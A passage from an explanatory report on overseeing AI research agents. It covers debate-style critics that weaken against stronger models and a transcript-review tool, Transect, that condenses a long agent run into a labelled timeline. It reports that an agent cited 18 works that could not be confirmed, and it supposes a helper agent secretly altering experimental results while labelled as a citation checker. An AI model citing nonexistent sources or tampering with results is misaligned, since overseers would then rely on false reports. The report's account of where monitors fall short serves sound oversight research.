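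*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar format, in which a critic may agree with a proposed answer or dispute it. The paper cites earlier findings that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. It also cites tests of four oversight methods, including debate, in which overseers succeeded less often when overseeing stronger models. A critic's record against one agent is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it when it raises no objection to a more capable agent's work. Developers still have to test the critic with seeded problems, as they would a monitor.

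### Helping people read

Someone eventually has to review what these systems find, and Pilditch and colleagues built Transect for that purpose. AISI presents it as a way to follow an agent's work and decide what to investigate closely. The user supplies a finished transcript, a description of the type of task, and a set of activities to look for. Ordinary software extracts recorded facts, such as token use and messages from the human operator, and a language model labels what the agent was doing at each point. Transect puts the facts and labels on one timeline, with links back to the transcript.

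For the 13-million-token run, this condensed the main agent's 580 outputs into 129 phases. Reviewing and writing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens, while the phases labelled as developing a solution took only about 22,000. A person could read those in just over an hour, compared with about 650 hours for the entire run.

The saving depends on how accurate the labels are. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times and gave 81.7% of them the same research label every time. But repeated agreement can also come from a shared blind spot, and here the judge and the agent were the same model.

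Transect used a human-written paper as a baseline when checking whether the works an agent had cited existed. Pilditch and colleagues searched three public registries for the agent's 46 cited works and could not confirm 18 of them. Registries have gaps, so an unconfirmed work may still exist. The team therefore ran the same search on a paper that human researchers had written on the same question, and only 4 of its 69 references went unconfirmed. At that rate, about 3 of the agent's 46 would have failed the search, so gaps in the registries are unlikely to explain all 18. The search also shows a reviewer which works to check by hand.

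The timeline is much weaker evidence about the helper agents, which produced most of the tokens. Transect labels each helper by its instructions, which may differ from what it did. If a helper sent to check citations had altered the experimental results instead, the timeline would still show it as a citation helper. A reviewer would have to read what the helper did to rule that out.
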